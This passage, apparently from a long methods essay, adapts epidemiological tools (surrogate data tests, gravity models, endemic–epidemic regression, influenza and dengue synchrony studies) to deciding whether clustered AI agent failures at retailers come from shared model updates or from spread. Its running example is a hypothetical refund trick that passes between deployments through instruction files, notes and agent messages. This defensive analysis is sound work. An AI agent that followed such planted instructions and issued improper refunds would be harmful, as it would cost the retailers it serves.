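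Deployments may respond differently to the same driver. *The Geographic Moran Effect* (Jiao, Yao and Thill, 2026) models a shared influence as a_s × g_t, where g_t is the driver at time t and a_s is the sensitivity of place s. Sensitivities can have opposite signs. The paper applies this model to US presidential elections from 2008 to 2024, where the same national events could push counties in different directions. Likewise, a new model version could make an agent worse at checking approvals but better at reading receipts, so that incidents rise at one retailer and fall at another. A null model that assumes every deployment responds equally can't account for these differences. But each extra sensitivity has to be estimated, usually from very few failures.

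### Testing with surrogate data

Some deployments will fail close together by chance, even when the model of expected failures is good. To estimate how often this happens, the investigator can generate *surrogate data*, artificial records that resemble the real ones but contain no link between deployments.

Yuan and Shou explain the general procedure in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*. The analyst calculates how strongly two series agree, then makes many surrogate versions of one series and calculates how strongly each agrees with the other series. If the real agreement is stronger than the agreement with all 19 of 19 surrogates, the p-value is 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05. When the series are independent, a sound test should give a p-value that low only 5% of the time.

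The false-positive rate depends heavily on how one makes the surrogates. The easiest way is to shuffle a series into random order, but this assumes that every order was equally likely, which is usually untrue of populations because today's number depends on yesterday's. Yuan and Shou simulated pairs of independent island populations and found that the shuffling test gave false positives in 30% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of population. They also tried *phase randomization*, which breaks a series into waves and shifts each wave by a random amount. Its false-positive rate was 4% for populations fluctuating around a stable level, but 21% for populations that drifted without one. A failure record that jumps after an update has no stable level either, so phase randomization is probably a poor choice for it.

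In the refund case, the surrogates must keep the effects of shared causes and remove only the link between retailers. One option is to shuffle each retailer's daily counts separately, swapping days only if they fall on the same weekday and under the same model version. This preserves the weekly cycle and the effect of the update but removes any tendency for one retailer's bad day to follow another's. If a retailer's bad days come in runs, swapping whole weeks is better.

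The other option is to simulate from the null model. Suppose the investigator finds 14 pairs in which a failure at one of the contractor's clients came within two days after a failure at another. The investigator uses the null model to generate 999 artificial records with the actual session counts and update dates. If 20 of them contain 14 or more such pairs, the p-value is (1 + 20)/(1 + 999) = 0.021. If the model includes all the important shared causes, those causes alone would produce at least 14 pairs only about 2% of the time. The simulated failures also need to be as bunched as real ones. A single bad note can ruin forty sessions at one retailer, and a simulation that treats those sessions as independent will make ordinary bursts look unusual.

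Some tests with a similar name answer a different question. Jiao and colleagues subtract each place's average and each date's average, then look for one pattern over time that accounts for much of the remaining variation. To test whether such a pattern could arise by chance, they shuffle the dates separately in each place. Shuffling removes all the remaining alignment between places, whatever its cause, so a low p-value shows that the places have something in common, which might be an unequal response to a shared driver. They also treat a dominant pattern as evidence against propagation. That seems too strong for AI incidents, because an instruction file that reached every deployment within an hour could also produce one dominant pattern.

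### The dispute over humidity and influenza

A dispute over whether humidity drives influenza worldwide centred on surrogates. Influenza follows the seasons closely in temperate countries, but its timing in the tropics is harder to explain. *Global environmental drivers of influenza* (Deyle, Maher and colleagues, 2016) used nearly 20 years of records from around the world and four environmental variables, and concluded that absolute humidity, and to a lesser extent temperature, drives outbreaks in both regions. Humidity's effect appeared to be U-shaped, with the balance between its positive and negative effects changing at around 75 °F (24 °C).

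*Convergent cross mapping* works backwards from effect to cause. If humidity affects influenza, then influenza counts should carry traces of past humidity. The researcher finds earlier periods when the counts followed a path similar to their recent one, and uses the humidity in those periods to estimate humidity now. If the estimates improve as the record gets longer, the researcher treats humidity as a cause.

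Influenza is seasonal, so its case counts indicate roughly what time of year it is, which is enough to guess the humidity even if humidity has no effect on influenza. Deyle and colleagues therefore compared the real humidity data with surrogates that kept the seasonal cycle but shuffled the departures from it. They counted humidity as a cause only if the influenza counts could be used to estimate real humidity more accurately than the surrogates.

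In a 2017 letter, "Does influenza drive absolute humidity?", Edward Baskerville and Sarah Cobey objected to a test result indicating that the weather affected the influenza virus. When they ran the test in the opposite direction, it often indicated that the virus affected the weather, as Daon recounts in *False Causes, Meet Attractor Dimension* (2025). That is impossible, so the original result was hard to trust too. Cobey had already found, in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, that the original form of the method was extremely sensitive to periodic fluctuations in simulations of two competing strains of a pathogen.

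George Sugihara, who had helped invent the method, replied with Deyle and another colleague, attributing the backwards result to synchrony. When a driver controls a system strongly enough, the two records become so alike that either can be used to reconstruct the other. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the method can give the wrong direction when a shared cycle is strong, which is when an investigator most needs help.

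Later work hasn't entirely settled the matter. Daon and colleagues developed a test meant to reject false causes, based on the idea that a cause shouldn't be more complex than its effect, because explaining the effect requires everything needed to explain the cause. In US data, the test rejected the claim that influenza drives humidity in 46 of 48 states, and it did not reject the claim that humidity drives influenza. However, failing to reject a cause is weaker than finding one, and Daon warns that the test loses power when two series are nearly identical. *Ozone as an environmental driver of influenza* compared three methods on weekly US data from 2010 to 2015. Two of them detected an effect of humidity on influenza a week later, but convergent cross mapping did not. All three detected an effect of ozone, which also varies with the seasons.

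Humidity probably affects influenza, given the laboratory evidence that it changes how well the virus survives in air. The dispute was mostly about whether outbreak records alone can show this effect. AI investigators should be at least as cautious, since they usually have weeks of data, while Deyle and colleagues had decades.

Studies of AI incidents lack a safeguard that studies of influenza and weather have. Influenza doesn't change the weather, so a method that finds it does must be faulty. But AI incidents can cause model updates, because vendors release new versions in response to complaints. A close association between updates and incidents could run in either direction, so it is worth asking the vendor why it released each version.

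### Too few drivers or too much freedom

A null model that omits a shared driver will produce false evidence of spread. Suppose, in the two-deployment example, that the update was silent and the investigator still used the old rate of 1 per 100,000. The model would predict 5 failures a week at the larger deployment and 0.5 at the smaller, but there would be about 30 and 3. Even the smaller excess would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Both deployments would exceed their predictions in the same week, probably with the larger one first. A surrogate test based on the old rate would correctly rule out coincidence, but the cause would be the update, not spread.

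Staggered updates can look like a travelling wave on a map, and they also produce false signs of spread in statistical tests. Yuan and Shou give an example of a hidden cause that reaches one series after one step and another after two. The first series then helps to predict the second, although it has no effect on it. A test for *Granger causality*, which is widely used to check whether one series improves predictions of another, would show a link. In the same way, if a vendor updates one retailer on Monday and another on Tuesday, Monday's failures will help to predict Tuesday's. Models of event data in which each event can trigger others are also prone to attributing the effects of an omitted cause to triggering.

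If the shared failure rate can take whatever value fits best each day, the null model can explain almost anything. Suppose six deployments normally have one failure a day each, and on Tuesday a trick passes between them and each has ten. The model will estimate that Tuesday's shared rate was ten times the usual rate, which leaves nothing to attribute to spread, even though spread caused nearly all of the failures. Jiao and colleagues make the related point that statistical terms for each date can absorb a common change without identifying the mechanism behind it.

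Smoothing and other routine corrections can hide spread. Daon warns that too much freedom in smoothing "lets anyone manufacture a convenient answer". Liebhold and colleagues have a similar concern about *prewhitening*, which removes the part of each series that its own past can predict. Prewhitening makes the usual significance tests more valid but may discard real synchrony.

The best protection is to take the null model's numbers from outside the suspicious cluster. Every change in the shared rate should have a documented reason, such as a release or an outage, and ideally the investigator should list these changes before looking at the failure dates. The new rate should come from deployments with no known connection to the cluster, or from rerunning the task on the old and new versions. If unconnected customers also went from 1 to 6 failures per 100,000 sessions on the day they received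 the update, the investigator can use 6 in the null model with some confidence. If their rate stayed at 1, the update alone can't explain the cluster.

Where such data are scarce, it makes sense to run both a strict model, with only the documented drivers, and a loose one, in which the shared rate can vary from week to week. A cluster that the strict model predicts needs no further explanation. A cluster that clearly exceeds what even the loose model predicts is much harder to attribute to a forgotten update. Many clusters will fall between the two, and for those, the timing of failures can't distinguish shared causes from spread without information about which deployments were connected.

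## The alternative model: spread along known routes

To test for spread, the investigator needs a second model, in which a failure at one deployment raises the expected number of failures at the deployments connected to it. Epidemiologists have built such models for disease spreading between cities, and measles in England and Wales before vaccination is one of the best-documented cases.

### Measles and the gravity model

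A gravity model estimates how much people travel between two cities from the cities' sizes and the distance between them. In its simplest form, travel between cities k and j is proportional to

N_k × N_j / d

where N is a city's population and d is the distance. Doubling either population doubles the travel, and doubling the distance halves it. Modellers usually raise each quantity to a power that they estimate from data. Truscott and Ferguson (2012), in *Evaluating the Adequacy of Gravity Models as a Description of Human Mobility*, fitted several versions to real records of movement. Simulated epidemics on their UK version closely matched those on the real movement data, except in the smallest places.

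Xia, Bjørnstad and Grenfell (2004), in *Measles Metapopulation Dynamics*, joined a gravity model to a model of measles within each town. Their model moves forward in steps of two weeks, roughly the time between one person's infection and the next. The expected number of new cases in town k is

β × S_k × (I_k + v_k)^0.97 / N_k

Here S_k is the number of people who can still catch measles, I_k is the number infected now, and v_k is the infection that visitors bring in. The transmission rate β rises and falls with the school terms in every town at once, so the model includes common forcing as well as coupling. After each step, births add to S_k and new cases reduce it. The average of v_k comes from the gravity formula:

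θ × N_k × (sum over all other towns j of I_j^1.5 / d_jk)

The number θ sets the overall strength of coupling. The exponent of 1.5 means that a city with four times as many cases exports eight times as much infection.

The researchers compared the model with records from 954 towns and cities. Measles infects susceptible children so quickly that it runs out of them in small places. *Structure, space and size* (Korevaar, Metcalf and Grenfell, 2020) reports that measles typically needs a population above 300,000 to persist. Smaller places depend on cities such as London to bring it back. The model reproduced this pattern of local extinction and reintroduction, although its towns were free of measles slightly more often than the real ones.

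It also produced travelling waves. In a simulation with one city of 5 million people and 500 satellites of 100,000, epidemics near the city coincided with the city's own, while those further away came later. In *Travelling waves and spatial hierarchies in measles epidemics*, Grenfell, Bjørnstad and Kappey had found the same pattern in real records, where 88% of places lagged behind London and the lag grew with distance for the first 30 km.

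The model failed in two regions. It didn't reproduce the timing in the urban north-west, where real epidemics came four to six weeks before London's. It also didn't reproduce the pattern in Norwich, where the big epidemics came in even years for 15 years after the Second World War, while Cambridge, 90 km away, had them in odd years. The two cities presumably had similar school terms, but a yearly cycle can't determine whether big epidemics fall in odd or even years, so places with the same seasonal forcing can stay out of step for a long time.

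Lau, Becker and colleagues (2020) later found, in *A competing-risks model explains hierarchical spatial coupling of measles epidemics*, that clusters of neighbouring towns had also played an important part in spreading measles, alongside the big cities. As vaccination made measles rarer in the 1970s and 1980s, more of the infections came from sources the researchers couldn't identify.

### Why case counts alone are not enough

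Xia and colleagues first tried to estimate θ by looking for the value that best predicted the next two weeks' cases, but a wide range of values did about equally well. Once a town has five to ten infected people, a few infected visitors make almost no difference, so only small towns between epidemics provide much information about coupling. Similarly, if a retailer's agent already fails every day, its failure counts are little help in telling whether a trick also arrived from outside. A deployment's first failure is much more informative.

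The researchers therefore chose θ to match the observed correlation between each town's epidemics and London's, so the model's agreement with that correlation is not evidence for the model. They recognised this and tested the model on other features, such as the gaps between epidemics.

Jandarov, Haran and colleagues (2011), in *Emulating a gravity model to infer the spatiotemporal dynamics*, examined the problem using simulated epidemics whose true gravity values they knew. With standard statistical methods, many combinations of values fitted about equally well, and the best-fitting combinations sometimes did not include the true one. Fitting the model to the size of the largest epidemics and the share of weeks without cases worked better. *Inference on high-dimensional implicit dynamic models using a guided intermediate resampling filter* (2017) later used 16 years of data to estimate the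 coupling among the 40 largest cities, with a confidence interval.

Korevaar and colleagues conclude from two decades of measles records that it is difficult to jointly infer epidemics and coupling without separate data on how people move. This is surely also true with six retailers and a few weeks of refunds, so the AI investigator has to measure the connections directly.

### The endemic–epidemic model

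Gravity models also need to know how many people are susceptible, and nobody has that figure for AI deployments. A simpler regression, which Held, Höhle and Hofmann proposed in 2005, doesn't require it. Meyer and Held (2013), in *Power-law models for infectious disease spread*, describe a later version, which has this basic form:

expected cases in i this week = background + a × (i's cases last week) + b × (weighted sum of last week's cases elsewhere)

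The *background*, or endemic part, covers cases that would occur without any earlier case, so the releases, usage cycles and other drivers in the null model belong here. The second term covers cases that follow from earlier ones in the same deployment, for instance because a bad note stays in an agent's memory. The third covers spread between deployments, with a weight w_ji for how much contact runs from each other deployment j to deployment i. The null model sets b = 0 but keeps a.

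Suppose retailer C has a background of 0.5 cases a week and had 5 cases last week. Retailer A had 20 cases and has a weight of 0.4 towards C, while B had 10 and a weight of 0.1. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the expected number at C is

0.5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × (0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.5 + 1 + 2.7 = 4.2

With b = 0, it would be 1.5. Only the background cases are seeds, so in this example about 12% of C's expected cases (0.5 of 4.2) arose independently.

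Actual counts will vary around these numbers, usually by more than they would under a Poisson distribution, where the variance equals the expected count μ. The model therefore uses a variance of μ(1 + ψμ), where ψ measures the extra variation. In Meyer and Held's application to German influenza, ψ was about 0.86, which gives an expected count of 4 a variance of about 18 instead of 4.

The choice of time step also matters. A model that uses only the previous week's cases is reasonable for influenza, where one infection leads to the next after an average of 3.6 days. But an instruction file can make two agents fail in the same week, and such a model will miss the connection. Hourly or daily counts are better if the logs allow them, and the model can include several earlier days to account for files that go unread for a while. *Spatio-Temporal Analysis of Epidemic Phenomena Using the R Package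 surveillance* (2014) describes free software for fitting the standard version of the model.

### Testing for spread by simulation

An estimate of b above zero is not enough to show spread, even if adding the term makes the model fit much better. For example, in *Model-based testing for space-time interaction using point processes*, Meyer, Warnke and colleagues (2015) asked whether psychiatric hospital admissions in Zurich spread between neighbours, since news of one admission might encourage someone nearby to seek help. In their model, a version for individual cases, each of 7,202 admissions could raise the admission rate within 250 metres for the next 14 days.

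A shuffling test found no evidence of spread between admissions, although adding spread seemed to improve the model's fit greatly. The usual statistic for comparing the models with and without spread was 115, and a value of about 4 is ordinarily significant for one extra term. The researchers then shuffled the admission dates 199 times, which removed any real spread, and fitted the model to each shuffled record. The estimated spread was larger than in the real data in 87% of the shuffled records. The real data also had slightly fewer pairs of admissions close in both place and time (2,408) than expected by chance (2,448).

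The fault was in the model's background, which treated people as evenly distributed within each quarter of the city. People live in clumps, so admissions tended to be close together even without spread, and the spread term absorbed this error. Someone investigating AI incidents could make the same mistake by giving every retailer an equal background when a few handle most of the refunds.

The test can detect spread, since it showed clear evidence of it in meningococcal disease, which is infectious. But shuffling dates works only if the background follows the same pattern over time in every place, and staggered updates violate this condition. So for AI incidents, it is safer to fit the full model to records simulated from the null model and check how often b is at least as large as the estimate from the real records.

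### Checking on held-out weeks

Another check is to fit both models to the earlier weeks and see which better predicts the later ones. A common measure is the *logarithmic score*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed count. Lower scores are better, and a model that put nearly all its probability on other counts gets a very high score.

Meyer and Held made predictions one week ahead for 140 German districts over 104 weeks, refitting the model each time. When influenza could spread only to adjacent districts, the average score was 0.5511. It fell to 0.5448 when the model allowed longer jumps, whose weights declined with distance. The difference per prediction is small, but it adds up to about 92 over 14,560 predictions, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0001.

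Both models in that comparison included spread. To test b itself, an investigator should compare a model that uses the background and each place's own recent cases with one that also uses cases from elsewhere. Meyer and Held also made this comparison when forecasting the whole 2008 influenza wave. On one score for the weekly counts in each district, adding spread with longer jumps improved the result from 2.58 to 2.29. On another, it made almost no difference (1.26 and 1.25). An investigator should choose the score in advance, or at least report all of them.

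If the model lacks a route, it can count cases that spread along that route as background. When Meyer and Held allowed longer jumps, the background's share of cases fell markedly, because the earlier model had counted infections that skipped over a district as background. So a value of b near zero is good evidence only against spread along the routes the investigator has measured. If the refund trick travelled through a private chat group that nobody recorded, the model will probably count those cases as background.

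For AI incidents, there may be too few later weeks to predict, especially if the vendor ships a fix. The investigator could instead hold out some deployments, fit the model to the rest, and predict which held-out deployments fail first. Even a good prediction isn't proof of spread, because an overlooked staggered update could also make b useful.

### Measuring contact between deployments

Epidemiologists often have records of movement that don't depend on data about the disease. *Networks and the Epidemiology of Infectious Disease* describes four main kinds: airline routes, journeys to work, the movement of dollar bills, and the movement of livestock. Such records can differ a lot from a formula's estimates. *Forecasting influenza activity using machine-learned mobility map* compared estimates of travel between counties in New York and New Jersey. A map of anonymised movements had a correlation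 of 0.9 with census data on commuting, but the estimates from a formula called a gravity model had a correlation of only about 0.5 with either.

There is no obvious distance between two AI deployments, so a gravity formula would be even harder to justify. The investigator needs a *contact matrix*, a table with a row for each deployment that might pass something on and a column for each that might receive it. Several kinds of record can supply the weights:

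| Route | What to count | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Shared users | Accounts that used i after using j | Account records, with identities hidden |
| Forums | Posts from j's users or staff that i's users or staff opened | Forum logs |
| Staff and contractors | Passages copied from j's files into i's | File histories |
| Packages | Code or instructions that j published and i installed | Package records |
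| Agent messages | Messages and files from j's agent that i's agent read | Agent logs |

The direction of copying matters, so if the contractor often copies text from retailer A's file into B's but never the reverse, w_AB should be large and w_BA zero.

Meyer and Held usually scale the weights so that each district's add up to 1, which makes sense for travellers because someone who goes to Munich can't also go to Stuttgart that morning. But a contractor can send the same whole file to each of five clients, so unscaled weights are probably more realistic for files and messages.

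Measured contact isn't necessarily the best predictor of spread. Meyer and Held cite a study of influenza in northern Norway in which weights based on distance did better than real traffic data. Perhaps the traffic data missed the people who were spreading the infection. Likewise, two retailers might exchange thousands of messages about deliveries and only one about refunds, so a count of all messages would be a poor guide to how a refund trick spread.

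The investigator should settle the matrix before looking at which deployments failed, using contacts from before the first failure. In the refund cluster, retailer A's agent first failed 23 days before the update, so the contacts should come from the months before that failure. Otherwise, the argument easily becomes circular. Suppose there are 20 retailers, six of them fail, and any two retailers have a 30% chance of some connection that a determined search would find. The six form 15 pairs, so searching only among them would turn up four or five connections and miss about 52 among the other 175 pairs. The failures would then seem to follow the connections closely, even if no failure had spread.

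Trying many routes and keeping the best one causes a similar problem. With ten unrelated routes and a 5% false-positive rate for each, the chance that at least one will appear significant by luck is about 40%. An investigator can estimate weights from the cases, as Meyer and Held did for the decline with distance, but must then repeat the whole search in the simulations and choose the weights without using the later weeks.

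### Comparing pairs of deployments

With enough deployments, a simple table can separate much of the effect of a shared model from the effect of contact. The investigator takes every pair in which one deployment has just had its first case and the other has not had any, and records how often the second has a case within 14 days. Here are some invented results:

| | Connected | Not connected | Difference |
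|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Different base models | 12% | 4% | 8 points |
| Difference | 28 points | 26 points | |

The baseline is the 4% for unconnected pairs on different models, which includes coincidences and any forcing that affects every model, such as a holiday rush. The estimated effect of sharing a model without contact is 26 points (from 4% to 30%). The estimated effect of contact is 8 points when the models differ (from 4% to 12%) and 10 points when the model is the same (from 30% to 40%).

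Among deployments on the same model, a second failure followed in 40% of cases when the deployments were connected and 30% when they were not. Someone who looked only at the connected ones might well blame the connection, but about three-quarters of their second failures would probably have happened without it. Cutting the channel would prevent about a quarter of them.

Whether a shared model makes spread easier depends on the measure. Contact raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points when deployments share a model and by 8 when they don't, but it multiplies the rate by only 1.3 in the first case, compared with 3 in the second. The best measure here may be the share of deployments that fail because of contact, among those that would not have failed otherwise. That share is 10 out of 70 (about 14%) for the same model and 8 out of 96 (about 8%) for different models. By this measure, which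 assumes that the two causes act independently, sharing a model does increase susceptibility, as in the mixed case.

These contrasts are fair only if the pairs are otherwise similar. Connected retailers may sell similar goods, have more sessions, or get their updates on the same day from the same contractor. Korevaar and colleagues had a similar problem comparing measles in urban and rural districts, because rural districts also tend to be smaller and further from big cities, so they matched each of 179 urban districts with a rural neighbour. An AI investigator could match connected and unconnected pairs by session counts and update dates. If some supposedly unconnected pairs had unrecorded contact, either directly or through a third deployment, the effect of contact would look too small.

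The comparison also needs many pairs. With 100 pairs in each cell, the 10-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to 23 points, so it could easily be chance. With 400, the interval would be about 3 to 17 points. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the pairs overlap. Six deployments make 15 pairs, and one unusual deployment affects five of them. A better test keeps the contact network fixed, randomly swaps the positions of deployments that share a model and update date, and recalculates the difference each time.

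### When weak coupling looks strong

Strong synchrony between connected deployments is a poor sign of strong coupling when failures come in cycles. Suppose bad notes build up in two agents' memories until their operators clear them, so failures peak every 10 days in one agent and every 10.2 days in the other. Without contact, the two cycles would drift from in step to opposite and back over about 510 days.

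Now suppose that each deployment slightly pulls the other's timing towards its own. If a full cycle is 360°, a simple model has the gap φ between them change each day by

0.7° − 2K sin φ

where 0.7° is the natural drift and K is the strength of the pull. The gap stops changing when sin φ = 0.7/(2K). If K is 3° a day, less than 1% of a cycle, the two settle only about four and a half hours apart. This is *phase locking*. Making the pull ten times stronger reduces the gap to about half an hour, but daily counts would look almost identical in both cases. Once the cycles lock, synchrony says very little about how strong the coupling is.

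Kendall, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2000), in *Dispersal, Environmental Correlation, and Spatial Synchrony in Population Dynamics*, note that a weakly correlated environment can also synchronize cycling populations. In the measles model of Xia and colleagues, every town's epidemics also came at the same time when coupling declined only slightly with distance. A period when two deployments were out of step, as Norwich and Cambridge were for a long time, can therefore be more informative than years when they were in step.

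### Why the two effects do not add

Shared forcing and coupling overlap even without cycles. Kendall and colleagues worked out by how much, using two identical populations that return steadily to their usual size after a disturbance. If shared forcing alone would produce a correlation of e, and movement alone would produce m, then both together produce

(e + m) / (1 + e × m)

If e and m are both 0.5, the total is 1/1.25 = 0.8, not 1. An investigator who subtracted the environment's known 0.5 would attribute only 0.3 to movement. In this model, dividing that 0.3 by 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 gives the correct value of 0.5. The total is close to e + m only when at least one of them is small.

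The value of m depends on how quickly populations recover from a disturbance, as well as on movement between them. In the same model, if 5% of each population moves to the other in every generation, m is about 0.1 when populations recover immediately and almost 0.4 when they keep 90% of the deviation from one generation to the next. Two agents with long memories could therefore appear much more strongly coupled than two that start afresh each day, even if both pairs exchange the same number of files.

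Kendall and colleagues warn that their formula may not hold for strongly nonlinear systems, and AI failures that appear suddenly after an update do not resemble a steady return to normal. The length of the record also matters. In *The effects of dispersal on spatial synchrony in metapopulations differ by timescale*, Luo, Reuman and colleagues (2021) found that movement between slowly recovering populations makes their long-term fluctuations more alike but their short-term ones less alike. With only a few weeks of data, connected deployments could therefore look less synchronized than unconnected ones, even though failures were passing between them.

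## How the two explanations fared for influenza and dengue

Influenza and dengue are good tests of these models because both explanations are plausible for each disease. Travellers carry influenza from city to city, but it also returns every winter. Travellers carry dengue too, but it needs mosquitoes to pass from one person to the next, and they depend on warmth and standing water. Researchers have compared travel with climate for both diseases, using far better records than anyone has for AI incidents. They have usually found some support for each explanation, but often left most of the variation between places unexplained.

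### Commuting and the order of spread

In *Synchrony, Waves, and Spatial Hierarchies in the Spread of Influenza*, Viboud, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2006) studied 30 years of influenza deaths in US states. Epidemics in two populous states were usually more synchronous than epidemics in two small ones, which suggests that influenza spread among the big populations first and reached the others later. The spread between states also correlated more closely with the number of people commuting between them than with distance. They then built a simple model in which most commuters travelled less than about 100 km and a few went much further. In both the model and the records, epidemics were more synchronous when influenza was more transmissible.

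Later tests with finer data gave less support to commuting. *Local Variations in Spatial Synchrony of Influenza Epidemics* compares the counties of one US state and reports that a gravity model predicted the spread better than commuting did. Leisure trips and other irregular travel may explain the difference.

In *Human mobility and the spatial transmission of influenza in the United States*, Charu, Zeger and colleagues (2017) used insurance claims for doctor visits to estimate when influenza took off in each of 310 cities over eight seasons. Each time influenza took off in another city, their model compared that city with those where it had not yet taken off, and estimated how much the city's links to infected cities had raised its chance of being next. Winter's effect would cancel out of this comparison if it raised the risk equally everywhere, but not if winter came earlier to some cities.

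The researchers tried distance, commuters and air passengers as measures of how closely two cities were linked. They compared the results using AIC, a score for which lower is better and a gap of 10 is usually strong evidence. Distance did best in six of the seven seasons they could fit, beating commuting by 8 to 57 points and air travel by 60 to 247. Commuting did best in the other season, by 9 points.

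Plain distance did better than data on actual journeys, evidently because influenza reached further than commuters did. When the distance between two cities grew tenfold, the number of commuters fell about 2,000-fold, but the risk of infection fell only about 160-fold. Charu and colleagues still think that local movement drives most of the spread, with commuting as one part of it.

Adding humidity to the model made no substantial difference. This doesn't contradict the evidence that humidity helps produce influenza's yearly cycle, because the model estimated which city influenza would reach next, not why it comes in winter. The model also assumed that humidity had the same effect everywhere.

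### How large a correlation travel should leave

In France, the link between commuting and influenza was real but looked tiny. Charaudeau, Pakdaman and Boëlle (2014), in *Commuter Mobility and the Spread of Infectious Diseases*, used weekly reports from over 1,300 doctors covering 26 epidemics in 95 départements (the main administrative districts). For every pair of départements, they recorded the correlation between the two epidemics in one table and the number of commuters in another. They then applied a *Mantel test*, which measures how well two such tables agree and checks the result against shuffled versions of one table.

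The Mantel correlation was 0.069 for commuting to work and 0.060 for commuting to school. Both were statistically significant, but commuting to work accounted for only about 0.5% of the variation between pairs (0.069 squared is about 0.005).

Substantial spread by commuters can produce a correlation that looks negligible, so a small coefficient does not show that commuting hardly mattered. Charaudeau and colleagues also simulated epidemics in which half of the infections happened at school or work, and commuters carried the virus between districts. The correlations in those simulations were only 0.106 for work and 0.121 for school.

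This probably has two causes. Only 15% of workers and 6.7% of schoolchildren left their département, so most commuting did not show up at that level. The simulated epidemics also soon looked much the same wherever they had started, which left few differences between pairs for commuting to explain. In the real epidemics, a related measure of the link with commuting was highest one to three weeks before the national peak, before influenza had spread everywhere.

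An investigator who finds a weak link between the retailers' contacts and their failures should run the same kind of simulation. If spread through those contacts would typically produce a coefficient of 0.1, an observed 0.07 is decent support for spread. If it would typically produce 0.6, 0.07 suggests that the contacts played little part. The French benchmark may be somewhat too high because each simulated epidemic began with a single infected child, which the researchers note probably reduces noise.

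The French study didn't include climate. Since most people commute to places nearby, which have similar weather, even the small correlation it found could partly reflect a shared cause.

### When distance stands for both

In *Analysis of multi-level spatial data reveals strong synchrony in seasonal influenza epidemics*, Morris, Freiesleben de Blasio and colleagues (2018) compared 136 Norwegian municipalities over 16 seasons. Synchrony in the size of epidemics had a correlation of −0.34 with distance and 0.35 with how similarly the temperature rose and fell, so either could have explained it. But municipalities that were closer together also had more similar temperatures, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and temperature similarity. The correlation between epidemic synchrony and distance shrank to −0.03 after controlling for temperature, and its correlation with temperature similarity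 shrank to 0.07 after controlling for distance.

So these data cannot show whether cases in nearby places rose and fell together because people travelled between them or because they had the same weather. The refund investigator would face the same difficulty if the contractor installed the model update for all its clients on one day and for nobody else. A few clients that got the update on another day would help much more than additional retailers that fit this pattern.

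Population was the only factor that remained correlated with synchrony in size after controls. The correlation was 0.40 before controls and at least 0.36 after controlling for distance, temperature or humidity. The number of air passengers between municipalities had no detectable association with synchrony.

For dengue in Brazil, Churakov, Villabona-Arenas and colleagues (2019), in *Spatio-temporal dynamics of dengue in Brazil*, put travel and climate in one equation. They had 16 years of monthly records with over 8.5 million cases, and divided the country into 161 regions for the main comparison. For each pair of regions, the model was

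synchrony = K × (N₁ × N₂)^β / d^α × c^γ

where N₁ and N₂ are the populations, d is the distance between the regions and c is the correlation between their climates. K sets the overall level. Setting γ to zero leaves a gravity model, and setting α and β to zero leaves only climate. The researchers fitted each version twice, once to the correlation between the regions' full case records and once to the agreement in the timing of their yearly cycles.

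| Model | Variation explained in full case records | Variation explained in yearly timing |
|---|---|---|
| Population only | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| Distance only | 7.9% | 13% |
| Gravity (population and distance) | 9.6% | 14% |
| Temperature only | 3.8% | 6.5% |
| Rainfall only | None | 18% |
| Gravity and temperature | 11% | 18% |
| Gravity and rainfall | 14% | 28% |

For the full records, travel seems to do better than climate (9.6% for the gravity model against 3.8% for temperature), but for yearly timing, rainfall does better than the gravity model. This makes sense if rain largely determines when the dengue season occurs, while the movement of infected people affects which years are bad.

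But most of the gravity model's success comes from distance, which alone explains 7.9% of the variation in the full records. Distance can reflect shared weather as well as travel, as it did in Norway, so it would be wrong to credit the whole 9.6% to travellers. Churakov and colleagues had no direct data on journeys, and they say they couldn't follow the virus from place to place using case counts alone.

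Even the best model left 86% of the variation in the full records unexplained, and 72% of the variation in timing. The researchers suggest that immunity and better data on movement might account for some of it. They also had to leave out pairs of regions with negative correlations, because the method uses logarithms. Those pairs are the least synchronized, so the results provide little evidence about why cases in some regions don't rise and fall together.

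### Synchrony without travel

Dengue epidemics sometimes coincide across whole regions of the world. In a 2015 study, van Panhuis and colleagues described travelling waves and synchronous epidemics across eight countries in Southeast Asia. The outbreaks of 1997 and 1998 were synchronous during a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that raised temperatures in the region. But *Unraveling varying spatiotemporal patterns of dengue and associated exposure-response relationships* reports that between 2012 and 2022, the cycles in Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore rarely overlapped, even though cases rose and fell together across regions within Thailand. The exception was 2021, when cases fell in all three countries because of measures against COVID-19.

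In *Periodic synchronisation of dengue epidemics in Thailand over the last 5 decades*, García-Carreras, Yang and colleagues tried to explain why epidemics in different places synchronise at some times and not at others. They used 51 years of records from 72 Thai provinces. Synchrony between the provinces' epidemics peaked about every 12.6 years, and synchrony in their temperatures peaked about every 12.5 years. These periods are close, but 51 years contain at most four such cycles, and the direct correlation between the two patterns was only 0.21 and not statistically significant (p = 0.060).

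The researchers then built a model that included immunity. Dengue has four types, and infection with one gives long-term immunity to that type and temporary protection against the rest. As this protection builds up and fades, outbreaks come in cycles of several years. Cycle length depends on temperature, so outbreaks in provinces with different climates fall out of sync. The researchers simulated six hypothetical places across a range of Thai climates and found no synchrony between them. When they added a single temperature swing that lasted a few years and affected all six places, the outbreaks temporarily synchronized. A swing one-fifth as large as the ordinary seasonal one was enough.

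With real temperatures from the 72 provinces, the model's pattern of synchrony had a correlation of 0.29 with the real pattern (p = 0.017), even though nobody in the model moved between provinces. Travel is therefore not necessary to produce something like the observed pattern, but the resemblance is loose, since a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The model also produced a strong synchronous event in the early 1970s that is missing from the real records. Doctors may have detected dengue less reliably then, or rainfall may have mattered too.

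García-Carreras and colleagues didn't fit a rival model that included travel, and they acknowledge that movement between places can in theory produce similar patterns. Their result shows that a shared cause could be enough to explain the patterns, but it doesn't rule out that travel contributed.

Similarly, AI agents whose memories fill up with bad notes at different speeds would normally fail at different times, but one disruptive model update could synchronize their failures for a while.

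### Recent studies of dengue in the Americas

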